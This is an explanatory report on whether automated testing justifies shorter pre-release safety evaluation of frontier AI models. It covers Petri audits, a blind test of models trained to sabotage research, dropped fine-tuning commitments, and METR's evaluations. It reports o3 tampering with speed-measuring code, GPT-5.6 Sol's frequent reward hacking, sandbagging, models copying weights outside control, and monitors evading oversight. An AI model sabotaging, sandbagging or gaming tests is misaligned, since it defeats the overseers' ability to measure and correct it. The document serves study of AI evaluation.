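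The figures are also uncertain. Anthropic chose the ten behaviours itself, and it acknowledged that planted flaws may not resemble those that arise by accident. Even if the ten had been a random sample of possible flaws, the red-teaming agent's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Anthropic had also used the hidden-goal exercise while developing the investigator, which may have inflated that agent's score. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post objected that the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours: doing deliberately poor research, and writing code rigged to pass particular tests.

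The red-teaming agent still needed people too. It produced many possibly worrying transcripts, and a researcher had to read them to find the real problems.

### Petri

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets other researchers run similar audits. Anthropic described the process as follows:

1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" in ordinary language, describing a situation or behaviour to investigate. For example, it might ask whether a model would resist being shut down.
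2. An auditor model makes a plan and simulates the setting, including people, documents and software tools. It then talks to the target model over several rounds, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
3. An autograder scores the transcript for deception, flattery, power-seeking and other behaviours.
4. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts and revises the instruction if necessary.

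Anthropic said that a researcher using Petri could test an idea about a model's behaviour "with only minutes of hands-on effort". Without Petri, the researcher would have to build the simulated setting, run the model, read the transcripts and combine the results. This is the three companies' most specific claim about time, and it is plausible given how many of those steps Petri takes over. But it covers only the human work of testing a single idea, and an audit includes many ideas, which someone has to think of.

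In a first trial, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 models from several developers. It called the results "very provisional", since 111 scenarios are too few to reveal many rare behaviours and the auditors are imperfect AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, but it also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which made its good behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the simulations more realistic.

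Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to build tests for Sonnet 4.5, which it received seven days before release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Petri may have helped the institute do more in that short time, although Anthropic did not use this to justify the length of the testing period.

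### A blind test of Anthropic's audit

Anthropic later tested whether a short audit of this kind could catch a dangerous model. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions. They ran Petri on all five with the settings for a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions.

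Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to examine the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly. He was more than 97% confident about each saboteur and saw a less than 50% chance that either harmless model was one.

Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The autograder had almost always flagged the other two models' acts of sabotage, but the software lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues noted that the software would have succeeded on its own if the harmless models had behaved as well as the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells.

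The experiment is the best evidence from any of the three companies that automation can make a short test effective. Two hours of an expert's time were enough because Petri had already produced and ranked the transcripts. But a company that relied on the summaries would have cleared two saboteurs, so the experiment is equally good evidence against removing the expert.

The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteur models to hide their behaviour or recognise audits. They considered testing with subtler sabotage an important next step. The audit also did not measure dangerous capabilities such as knowledge of biological weapons. When Anthropic later released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, it wrote that basic questions about auditing agents were still "wide open", including which tools they should use.

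### The companies compared

The testing times in the table below come partly from miclchen's list of how long outside evaluators had access to models. The blogger compiled the list with help from an AI model and checked only some entries, so it may have gaps.

| Company | Claim about automation | Evidence published | Testing time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | GOAT finds flaws faster and frees experts to look for new ones | GOAT's success rates against several models, compared with another automated attack | None in the Llama 4 announcement, and no Meta model in miclchen's list |
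| Google | Automated red teaming widens coverage and speeds up the work of fixing problems | Rates of unsafe replies and successful attacks for several Gemini models | "A number of weeks" for outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, the only Google model in the list |
| Anthropic | Auditing agents save researchers' time and help audits keep up with AI development | Detection rates for planted flaws and, in 2026, a blind test with a human auditor | Outside testers' access to several Claude models, often about a week or less |

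## The critics' case that slower tests were dropped, not automated

OpenAI's critics mostly accepted that software can run tests quickly. But they argued that automation justifies a shorter testing period only if it does the work people used to do, and that OpenAI had narrowed some of its slowest and most expensive testing or made it optional.

The anonymous testers who spoke to the Financial Times complained about haste. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," one of them said. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, named a particular kind of test that he thought OpenAI might be skipping. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, had wanted the same kind of test since 2022. He added that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Zach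 Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, compared the old and new versions of the Preparedness Framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and concluded that OpenAI had ignored some of its earlier promises.

### Expert tests missing from o3's system card

The testers did not say publicly which tests had become less thorough, but OpenAI's system cards give some idea. The card for o3-mini, a smaller model released on 31 January 2025, lists ten tests of biological and chemical risk (OpenAI, 2025). The card for o3, published eleven weeks later, lists four, all from the earlier ten.

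Three of the six missing tests needed experts to work with the models or judge their answers:

- In one, 46 biologists compared answers from several models with answers from human experts, and judged which were more accurate, clearer and easier to carry out in a laboratory.
- In another, seven biologists spent a week answering questions about biological threats with help from a version of o3-mini that did not refuse. All seven found that it helped significantly, even though they also had the internet.
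- There was also a campaign in which experts examined whether models could help someone design new chemical or biological weapons.

The week-long test alone would have taken longer than some of o3's testers reportedly had. OpenAI was already running the four remaining tests alongside the expert tests in January, so it had not created the four as replacements.

This comparison is limited because OpenAI may have run tests on o3 that it left out of the card, as it did with some minor ones for o3-mini. Some of the omissions also matter little, since OpenAI had already described one of the missing question sets as less diverse than another that it kept. But OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It therefore stopped listing the expert tests just as it became harder to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

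OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks under the framework and made them a subject for further research. For o3-mini, ten specialists had held 123 conversations with the model about such weapons. OpenAI's stated reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That may be a good reason to give the work lower priority, but it is unrelated to automation.

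### Tests on fine-tuned models

Adler complained more specifically that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test models it had deliberately trained to be better at dangerous tasks. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) included the promise, but version 2 does not.

| Subject | Framework of December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI will test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | OpenAI will match its methods to the access it expects misusers to have, for example by fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" |
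| Timing | As often as needed, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles | Before release, and during development if OpenAI foresees a severe risk at that stage |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties will audit the results | Third parties will evaluate a model if OpenAI decides that it warrants deeper testing, and if this is feasible |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and train it further.)

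Suppose someone asks a model how to fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus. The released model refuses. A helpful-only version answers from its general training. A fine-tuned version may give better advice because it has also practised on hundreds of similar laboratory problems, with a reward for each correct answer. A well-funded group with access to the weights could build the fine-tuned version itself, so testing only the other two versions would underestimate what that group could do.

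Adler made this argument in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, while the 2023 promise was still in force. He wrote that OpenAI was the only company to have made such a commitment and called its vision "truly laudable and great", but he could not tell from its published reports whether it was following through. Kokotajlo commented below the post that in 2022, as his team began work on dangerous-capability tests, he had said the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included fine-tuning. His colleagues had agreed and said they would add it eventually. Almost three years later, he was sad that fine-tuning was "still not the norm". Presumably he feared that a reassuring result from a weak test would give people false confidence.

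The public evidence supports Adler's doubts. The only model that OpenAI's o3-mini card labels as fine-tuned is GPT-4o, which was older and less capable. OpenAI gave it and several other models three computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as ordering DNA. The fine-tuned GPT-4o failed two of them every time but succeeded 10% of the time on the third, which involved a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Every other model failed that third task every time, but one version of o3-mini, without this fine-tuning, succeeded 92% of the time on each of the other two. A fine-tuned o3-mini might have done well on all three, but OpenAI did not report testing one.

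For o3, OpenAI reported "custom post-training" and gave the helpful-only version as its example. Training a model to stop refusing is a form of fine-tuning, but it does not teach the model to do dangerous tasks better, which is what the 2023 promise was about.

OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for methods such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly, The Decoder reported. The reply did not address Adler's argument, which was based on OpenAI's own commitment. "If it is not following through on this commitment, the public deserves to know," he told the Financial Times. Four days after that article, OpenAI published version 2, which no longer committed it to such tests for most models. The change log lists twelve key changes, including a lower priority for safety drills, but does not mention the fine-tuning promise. Adler welcomed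 much of the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

The text of version 2 supports a better defence. People who use a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, can send it messages but cannot retrain it at will, so it makes some sense to test what they could actually do. However, thieves might steal the weights, and OpenAI sometimes lets customers fine-tune its models, though the framework does cover customer fine-tuning. Testers with only a few days also may not find the prompts that bring out a model's full ability, and fine-tuning helps guard against this. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what a model can do, although the point of testing is to find an upper bound. Testing a fine-tuned model brings the result closer to an upper bound.

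The critics are right that OpenAI narrowed this commitment, and automation cannot explain the change. An automated test measures whichever version staff give it, so it cannot replace building a more dangerous version. But the evidence does not show that OpenAI saved weeks on o3 by dropping these tests. Stein-Perlman believes OpenAI had ignored the promise all along. If so, tests of fine-tuned versions were rarely part of the schedule, and their absence does little to explain why testing became shorter.

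### Testing checkpoints

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a different model from the one testers had evaluated. The concern is that late training can add abilities or change when a model refuses, and testers who saw only an earlier checkpoint would miss these changes. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

OpenAI's record differs between automated and human tests. The company reported that it ran scalable evaluations on o3 throughout training and on several checkpoints, then ran a final set of automated tests on the launch candidates. The criticism largely fails for this part of the testing, where automation is an advantage.

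Human testing is harder to repeat on each new checkpoint than automated testing. For o3, OpenAI gave red teamers testing for image-related problems a series of near-final checkpoints and combined the results. METR also tested earlier checkpoints, although OpenAI said that outside assessors received the launch candidates too. In one experiment, METR asked the model to make a piece of software run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts the model tampered with the code that measured the software's speed. The system card does not show whether the released o3 cheated more or less often.

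The o3-mini card shows the same division. Red teamers and participants in two persuasion tests used a near-final checkpoint, while OpenAI ran all other tests on the final model. One of the red-teaming exercises, a public contest to get past the model's safeguards, opened 27 days before release. OpenAI wrote that the final version contained only "small incremental post training improvements" and that the results from the human tests remained valid.

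That may well be true, and requiring people to test only the final model would either delay the release or leave them less time. But OpenAI asked the public to take the similarity on trust. It had run the same automated tests on checkpoints and launch candidates, so it could have published how much the scores changed between them. Even a small change would not be conclusive for problems that only people had found, but it would be better evidence than an assurance.

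This criticism therefore applies mainly to the human tests. It also points to a side effect of automation, since automated results can stay current as releases become more frequent, while expert results increasingly describe a slightly older model.

### Optional outside evaluation

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often audits took place, which left a loophole. In a hypothetical example of a dangerous model, OpenAI described an audit that confirmed the safeguards before release, but added that this assumed "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

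Version 2 replaced the audits with optional outside evaluations. An auditor checks whether the company's own results are sound, while an external evaluator usually runs separate tests and may never see how the company got its scores. An external evaluator could therefore do excellent work on o3 without noticing a fault in OpenAI's biology tests.

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored the promise of audits and called the new wording "weaker but more honest". His description of the wording seems right. The critics can show that OpenAI made outside evaluation optional, but o3 was still tested by three organisations and two government institutes.

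The rule matters more when evaluators are busy or short of money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the pace of AI development and the rising cost of computing were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Under version 2, a shortage of evaluators is a reason to go ahead without them. A firmer commitment would require a company to wait or pay for more evaluators.

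### GPT-4.1 and its missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card three days after the Financial Times article, so the omission looked like part of the same pattern. OpenAI defended it by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When the company later brought the model to ChatGPT, it added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with it, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. By then, researchers had accused the company of lowering its transparency standards.

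This is fairly convincing about how dangerous the model is. Even o3, which OpenAI did call a frontier model, was below the High level in every area, so a less capable model would most likely be below it too.

The defence is less convincing about disclosure. OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, and it said GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). A short card listing the tests and scores would have let outsiders check how OpenAI classified GPT-4.1. But a company can test a model without publishing the results, so the missing card does not show which tests OpenAI ran or how long they took. GPT-4.1 is therefore the critics' weakest evidence that OpenAI dropped slower tests.

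### The fine-tuning study of August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI did the kind of testing Adler had asked for. It was about to release the weights of the two gpt-oss models, and could not take them back if the models turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of such models should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including fine-tuning.

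*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by OpenAI's own researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, gives the details. The researchers played the part of an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. In that role, they trained the larger of the two models further, using OpenAI's best methods.

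They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. This did not reduce its general ability. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it worked on relevant problems. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert mistakes into real procedures and trained the model to spot them. For hacking, they trained it on easier capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They did not try to improve its ability to do AI research, because they judged it was far from the High level and that a little more training would not change this.

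On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts. The gain came partly from no longer refusing and partly from greater skill. On faulty laboratory procedures, the model still did worse than the experts after fine-tuning.

Overall, the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 on OpenAI's own tests, beating it by one point on one biology test and doing worse on the others. On four further biology tests from SecureBio, the two were about level on average. The fine-tuned model was only slightly better at biology than other models with public weights, which Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned, so the real gap was probably smaller. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even with this training, gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in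 cybersecurity.

OpenAI also had outsiders check the methods, which is close to the audit it had promised in 2023. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent. The review was useful because METR had asked for extra checks on the test with faulty laboratory procedures, and an earlier version of that test turned out to overstate what models could do. OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models.

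METR could not find out what score would have made gpt-oss too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. It also limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. That limit roughly indicates how long such work can take, and improvements that need the full 14 days do not fit into a window of less than a week unless staff start on an earlier checkpoint.

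### Closed models after the study

The study also left a gap in the evidence about o3. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High level. They used a helpful-only version of o3 to stand in for what an attacker could get by tricking the closed model. This follows the rule in version 2 that tests should match the access a misuser would have, but it also means that OpenAI had judged o3 without the kind of training it gave gpt-oss.

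That could have mattered, because o3 was close to the threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but the one about faulty laboratory procedures. Special training on such procedures did not bring gpt-oss up to the experts' level. The same training might have failed with o3 too, but o3 was the stronger model and started closer to that level. OpenAI has published no result that shows whether it would have worked.

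OpenAI was able to run such tests on closed models. METR reported that the early draft it reviewed contained preliminary results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, which OpenAI had released in April alongside o3. In the published paper, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o4-mini trained only to stop refusing to check whether removing some biology material from gpt-oss's training data had made gpt-oss worse at biology. OpenAI tried the full method on o4-mini apparently to develop the method, not to decide on a release.

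Fine-tuned testing does not seem to have become routine for closed models since then. The specialists who probed GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent had helpful-only versions. OpenAI had also begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, which is a reasonable alternative to some of this testing. If a company assumes that a model is dangerous and adds the safeguards, it no longer needs fine-tuning to find out whether the model has reached that level. It would still need to find out how close the model is to the Critical level. The alternative also doesn't help with models the company still classifies as below High, and a low score on a quick test has the most influence on the decision to release those models.

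## The view that the length of the pre-release window is the wrong measure

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about how much testing fits into the days before a launch. Three months before the Financial Times article, METR, one of o3's outside testers, had argued that developers and evaluators focus too much on the launch. On this view, some of the worst risks can go unchecked even with a long pre-release window, and a short one may be acceptable if outsiders learn enough about the model in other ways.

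### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) starts with ordinary product testing, such as crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Testing these products before sale makes sense because they mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model could also do serious harm while only its developer has it. Thieves could steal the weights, or an employee could secretly misuse the model. Even during training, a model working as an agent could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

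Tests just before release do little to prevent theft of a model's weights, and they come too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or tell its staff to stop using it, but thieves can steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was also unreleased, so a later launch date would not have prevented the break-in. An earlier and more accurate estimate of the model's abilities might have led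 OpenAI to monitor it.

Windows of the same length can also differ in how long staff use a model before any outside check. Suppose staff start using a model on 10 March, external evaluators get it on 10 April and the company releases it on 24 April, a window of two weeks. The company could extend the window to six weeks by postponing the release to 22 May. That would give evaluators more time to find dangers to the public, but staff would still have used the model for a month without any outside check. The company could instead get a six-week window by keeping the release date and giving evaluators access on 13 March, three days after internal use began. METR's argument supports the second change much more than the first.

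### Why a test of a finished model proves little by itself

When METR published its o3 results in April 2025, it repeated its view that capability testing before deployment was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as quoted in The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

The length of the testing window is only part of the problem. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the evaluator knows that it can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the evaluator's scaffold may be poor, the developer may have trained the model in a way that suppresses the ability, or the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Repeating the test for another week may not help the evaluator tell these explanations apart, since the model could fail for the same reason every time.

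Reasoning models made sandbagging a more practical concern. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that hidden reasoning makes it difficult to evaluate a model well. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before answering has more opportunity than one that answers at once to work out that it is being tested and should play down its abilities. If it did, an outsider who could not read the reasoning would see only a poor answer.

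METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how little a score can settle. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in reward hacking more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts:

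| Treatment of reward hacking | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, mainly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. Extra time might have let METR repair or replace some of the tasks, but its conclusion depended heavily on information from the developer.

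### What METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5

METR had first used such information systematically in its evaluation of GPT-5, which lasted three weeks and ended before the model's release in August 2025. It asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that an outsider cannot learn by testing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers. The last column below gives an example of how METR's results could have been misleading if the assumption had been false.

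| METR's assumption | OpenAI's answer, in summary | What could otherwise have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training had not given the model a reason to hide information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning | The model could have looked weaker or more honest than it was |
| There was no reason to expect a large jump in its ability to sandbag or sabotage research | Its measured abilities fitted the trend for the computing power used, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model could have deceived METR in ways that earlier models could not |
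| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | OpenAI's staff could have been getting much more out of the model than METR did |

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 15 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for o3. By itself, this estimate describes how the model did on METR's tasks with METR's tools. If OpenAI had built a scaffold that made the model five times as capable, the estimate would have been correct for METR's setup but a poor guide to the danger inside OpenAI. METR could not have ruled out such a scaffold by running its own tests for longer, but OpenAI's answer made it much less likely.

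OpenAI's answers also affected what METR could learn from the model's reasoning, which it examined partly with software. METR found no clear evidence of sandbagging. If OpenAI had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model might have learned to leave them out, and this finding would have meant little. OpenAI said it had applied no such direct pressure, which made the lack of suspicious reasoning more informative.

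With this background, METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to do any of the following:

- speed up AI researchers more than tenfold
- significantly mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development
- copy itself and keep running outside human control

METR acknowledged that its tests lacked rigorous countermeasures against a model trying to fake the results. It judged that GPT-5 could have faked them undetected only if there had been an improbable leap in its abilities, or a similar change in the tools it could use or in how faithfully its written reasoning reflected its thinking. Information from OpenAI suggested that no such change had occurred. METR said this information gave it much higher confidence than in earlier pre-deployment evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* for summer 2025 called the evaluation "a big step forward", but added that the approach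 would need considerable work as models rapidly improved.

The checklist has an obvious weakness because the company under evaluation supplied the answers. An answer such as "no known evidence" is also only as reliable as the company's own search. If OpenAI's staff had not tried hard to improve the model's performance, they could truthfully have said they knew of no way to improve it drastically.

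METR also noted in the system card that if it had found significant risks of these kinds, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it received the model. It therefore looked ahead, and expected its conclusions to hold for further improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI had released those two models a little under four months apart, so at the same pace this assurance would have lasted until about the end of 2025.

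### Assessing the company as a whole

If the risks begin before release and the developer's information matters, it makes sense to test during development and to examine the company as well as each model. In January 2025 METR recommended that developers forecast a model's abilities before training it and test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better protection of weights, monitoring of internal use, disclosure of how a company decides to build more capable models, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

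Some of this was already common in companies' written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI had run its scalable evaluations throughout o3's training. These arrangements lacked an outsider who could see the results, ask about them and compare them with how staff used the model.

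METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November set out a plan to periodically assess the risk that each company might lose control of its AI, "as opposed to focusing on a single model". METR would combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. The evidence would include tests of the most advanced models, effects already visible in the world, forecasts, and information requested from the companies. METR wrote that the GPT-5 evaluation had inspired the plan.

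The first result was the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodic assessment looked "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing one model when it becomes public. METR was judging its own method, but the reasoning is sound, because an evaluator that looks only at released models can miss the strongest ones a company has. METR lists a second exercise of this kind from August to October 2026.

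A company can also write its own risk report and ask outsiders to check the argument. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) wrote in its original review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A test score alone would not have exposed the gaps in Anthropic's argument, and the review shows that an evaluator can publicly disagree with a company that gives it access.

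### Objections to giving up the window

Evaluators are still short of time under periodic assessment, because they have to run tests, question staff and check the answers, now at several companies at once. The first exercise took place in February and March 2026, and METR published the report in May. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports came out roughly two to three months after the reports. That may be fast enough to judge a company's general practices, but it is too slow to stop the release of a particular model.

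An assessment can also become outdated before the next one is done. Evaluators can leave a margin for progress, as METR did with GPT-5 and Google does with its alert thresholds, but the margin has to be larger if models improve quickly or reviews are far apart. A company would still need to test each important new model to check whether it exceeded the margin.

Access to confidential information also gives the company some control over what an evaluator can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said it had not changed its conclusions in response to their review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. It therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Periodic reviews require more confidential information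 than a test of one model, so they could make this problem worse.

METR works mainly on loss of control, while much of the dispute over o3 was about misuse. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous inside a company, but far more dangerous when millions of strangers can use it. Releasing a model's weights publicly is also irreversible. In its January 2025 argument, METR accepted that testing before deployment could prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It called such testing "likely a necessary measure" and did not want developers to stop. METR has also continued this testing itself, evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

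### What each side gains from the argument

On this view, the developers are right that the number of days is a poor measure of how safe a release is. An evaluator with one week, good tests and honest answers about training may learn more than one with two months and no information from the developer. Automated tests are also well suited to use during development. But METR asked for the checklist because it could not take scores at face value, so its reasoning does not support a quick release based on automated scores alone.

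The critics have a stronger case on what good testing requires. METR wrote in GPT-5's system card that models closer to dangerous levels would need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning. Adler had accused OpenAI of neglecting that kind of test. The view also weakens OpenAI's defence of o3. A short window is easier to justify when a company gives evaluators early access and detailed information, but METR described the assurance checklist as new in August 2025, four months after OpenAI released o3.

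## Do automated tests find what expert testers find?

The main evidence OpenAI published alongside its claim about automation was the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The card describes the company's automated tests in some detail, but OpenAI gave no figure for the time automation had saved and did not test people and software on the same task to compare what each found. Other research and several later episodes provide some of this missing evidence.

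### What OpenAI automated for o3

Automated results take up most of the card. People did more of the work in red teaming and outside evaluation, although the outside evaluators also used a lot of automation.

| Area | OpenAI's automated tests | Red teaming and outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refusals, known tricks for getting round them, and requests that include images | Outside red teamers looked for unsafe replies to images |
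| Biology and chemistry | Four sets of questions | About 1,000 hours of red teaming on biological risks; two government institutes |
| Cybersecurity | Hacking challenges and two simulated networks | Pattern Labs; two government institutes |
| AI self-improvement | Interview questions, programming tasks and attempts to replicate research papers | METR, on the model's ability to work alone |
| Deception | None listed | Apollo Research |

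Some automated tests found things that a person chatting with the model could easily have missed. On a set of questions about people, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate (how often the model made things up) of 33% for o3 and 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI noted that o3 tended to make more claims overall, both right and wrong, but said it needed more research to explain the difference. An expert would soon have noticed that o3 sometimes invents facts, but finding that it did so twice as often as o1 takes a large set of questions and consistent scoring.

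Other tests reused what people had found earlier. OpenAI kept a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) from past red teaming, and o3 resisted essentially all of them. Software can repeat this test on every new version, which is useful because an update can easily reopen an old weakness. The result is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

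On requests involving images, o3 refused slightly more reliably than o1 in OpenAI's automated tests, scoring 99% or 100%. Red teamers, who compared replies without knowing which model had written them, also tended to judge o3 safer. But the system card gives only their overall ratings and doesn't list the unsafe replies they obtained, so an outsider cannot tell whether the red teamers found problems that the automated tests missed.

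### How far to trust the biology scores

OpenAI thought o3 was closer to the High level in biology than in any other area, so errors in its biology tests mattered most. OpenAI had checked the autograder for its long-form questions on biological threats against one expert, but did not publish how often the two agreed. It adjusted the grading but did not report a further check on answers that neither the autograder nor the expert had seen before.

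Even a high agreement rate could be misleading. Suppose the expert judges 20 of 100 answers to be dangerously accurate. An autograder that marked every answer wrong would agree with the expert 80% of the time but miss all 20 dangerous answers. To trust a model's low score, a reader needs to know how often the autograder accepted answers that the expert considered accurate. A check against one expert also cannot show whether other experts would have graded differently.

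OpenAI warned that this test was "reaching saturation", the point at which a test can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. The only scores it gave in its text were above 20% in every category, which does not seem close to a ceiling. OpenAI apparently gave the warning because the versions trained not to refuse could now put together relevant information on all five stages of creating a threat. Its coding interview questions had the same problem, because o3 answered them almost perfectly.

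The virology test had a different limitation. Every model that OpenAI tested beat the average human expert on it, including the much older GPT-4o, so beating that average said little about whether o3 posed a new danger. The remaining two tests were more informative:

- On faulty laboratory procedures, only one version of o3 beat the median expert score of 42%. It had web access and no refusals. No version reached 54%, the score for the experts' consensus answers.
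- On questions that normally take hands-on experience to answer, o3 did better than 80% of the experts, but not as well as their consensus answers, which scored 80%.

Together, these results support OpenAI's conclusion that o3 was near the High level without clearly reaching it, but they are not precise enough to show how near. That imprecision would have been a good reason to bring in more experts, since reusing a test saves the least work when its scores have become hard to interpret.

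OpenAI called its results lower bounds because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs, different scaffolds or "novel interactions" could bring out behaviour it had not seen. "Novel interactions" fairly describes what a good expert tester contributes.

A simulated attack on a small online shop shows how much a test's setup can matter. o3 had to break into the shop's network and find sensitive data. In 30 attempts per setup, it never succeeded alone or with a rough plan, but it succeeded fairly reliably when OpenAI gave it partial code for the solution. A real attacker would probably have far less help, so OpenAI was reasonable not to treat o3 as dangerous on this basis. But without help, o3 would have scored zero whether it lacked one step or all of them, and staff had to vary the setup to find out which.

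### Direct comparisons of people and software

The nearest thing in the card to a comparison of automated and human findings is a test of a safeguard, a monitoring model that reads conversations and blocks replies about biological weapons. Red teamers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous help and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI then ran the monitor on those conversations, and it caught all but four (98.7%).

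That is a strong result for recognising danger, but it doesn't measure the ability to find it, because people had written all 309 conversations. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers could change their approach after the monitor blocked them, which the red teamers in this replay could not do.

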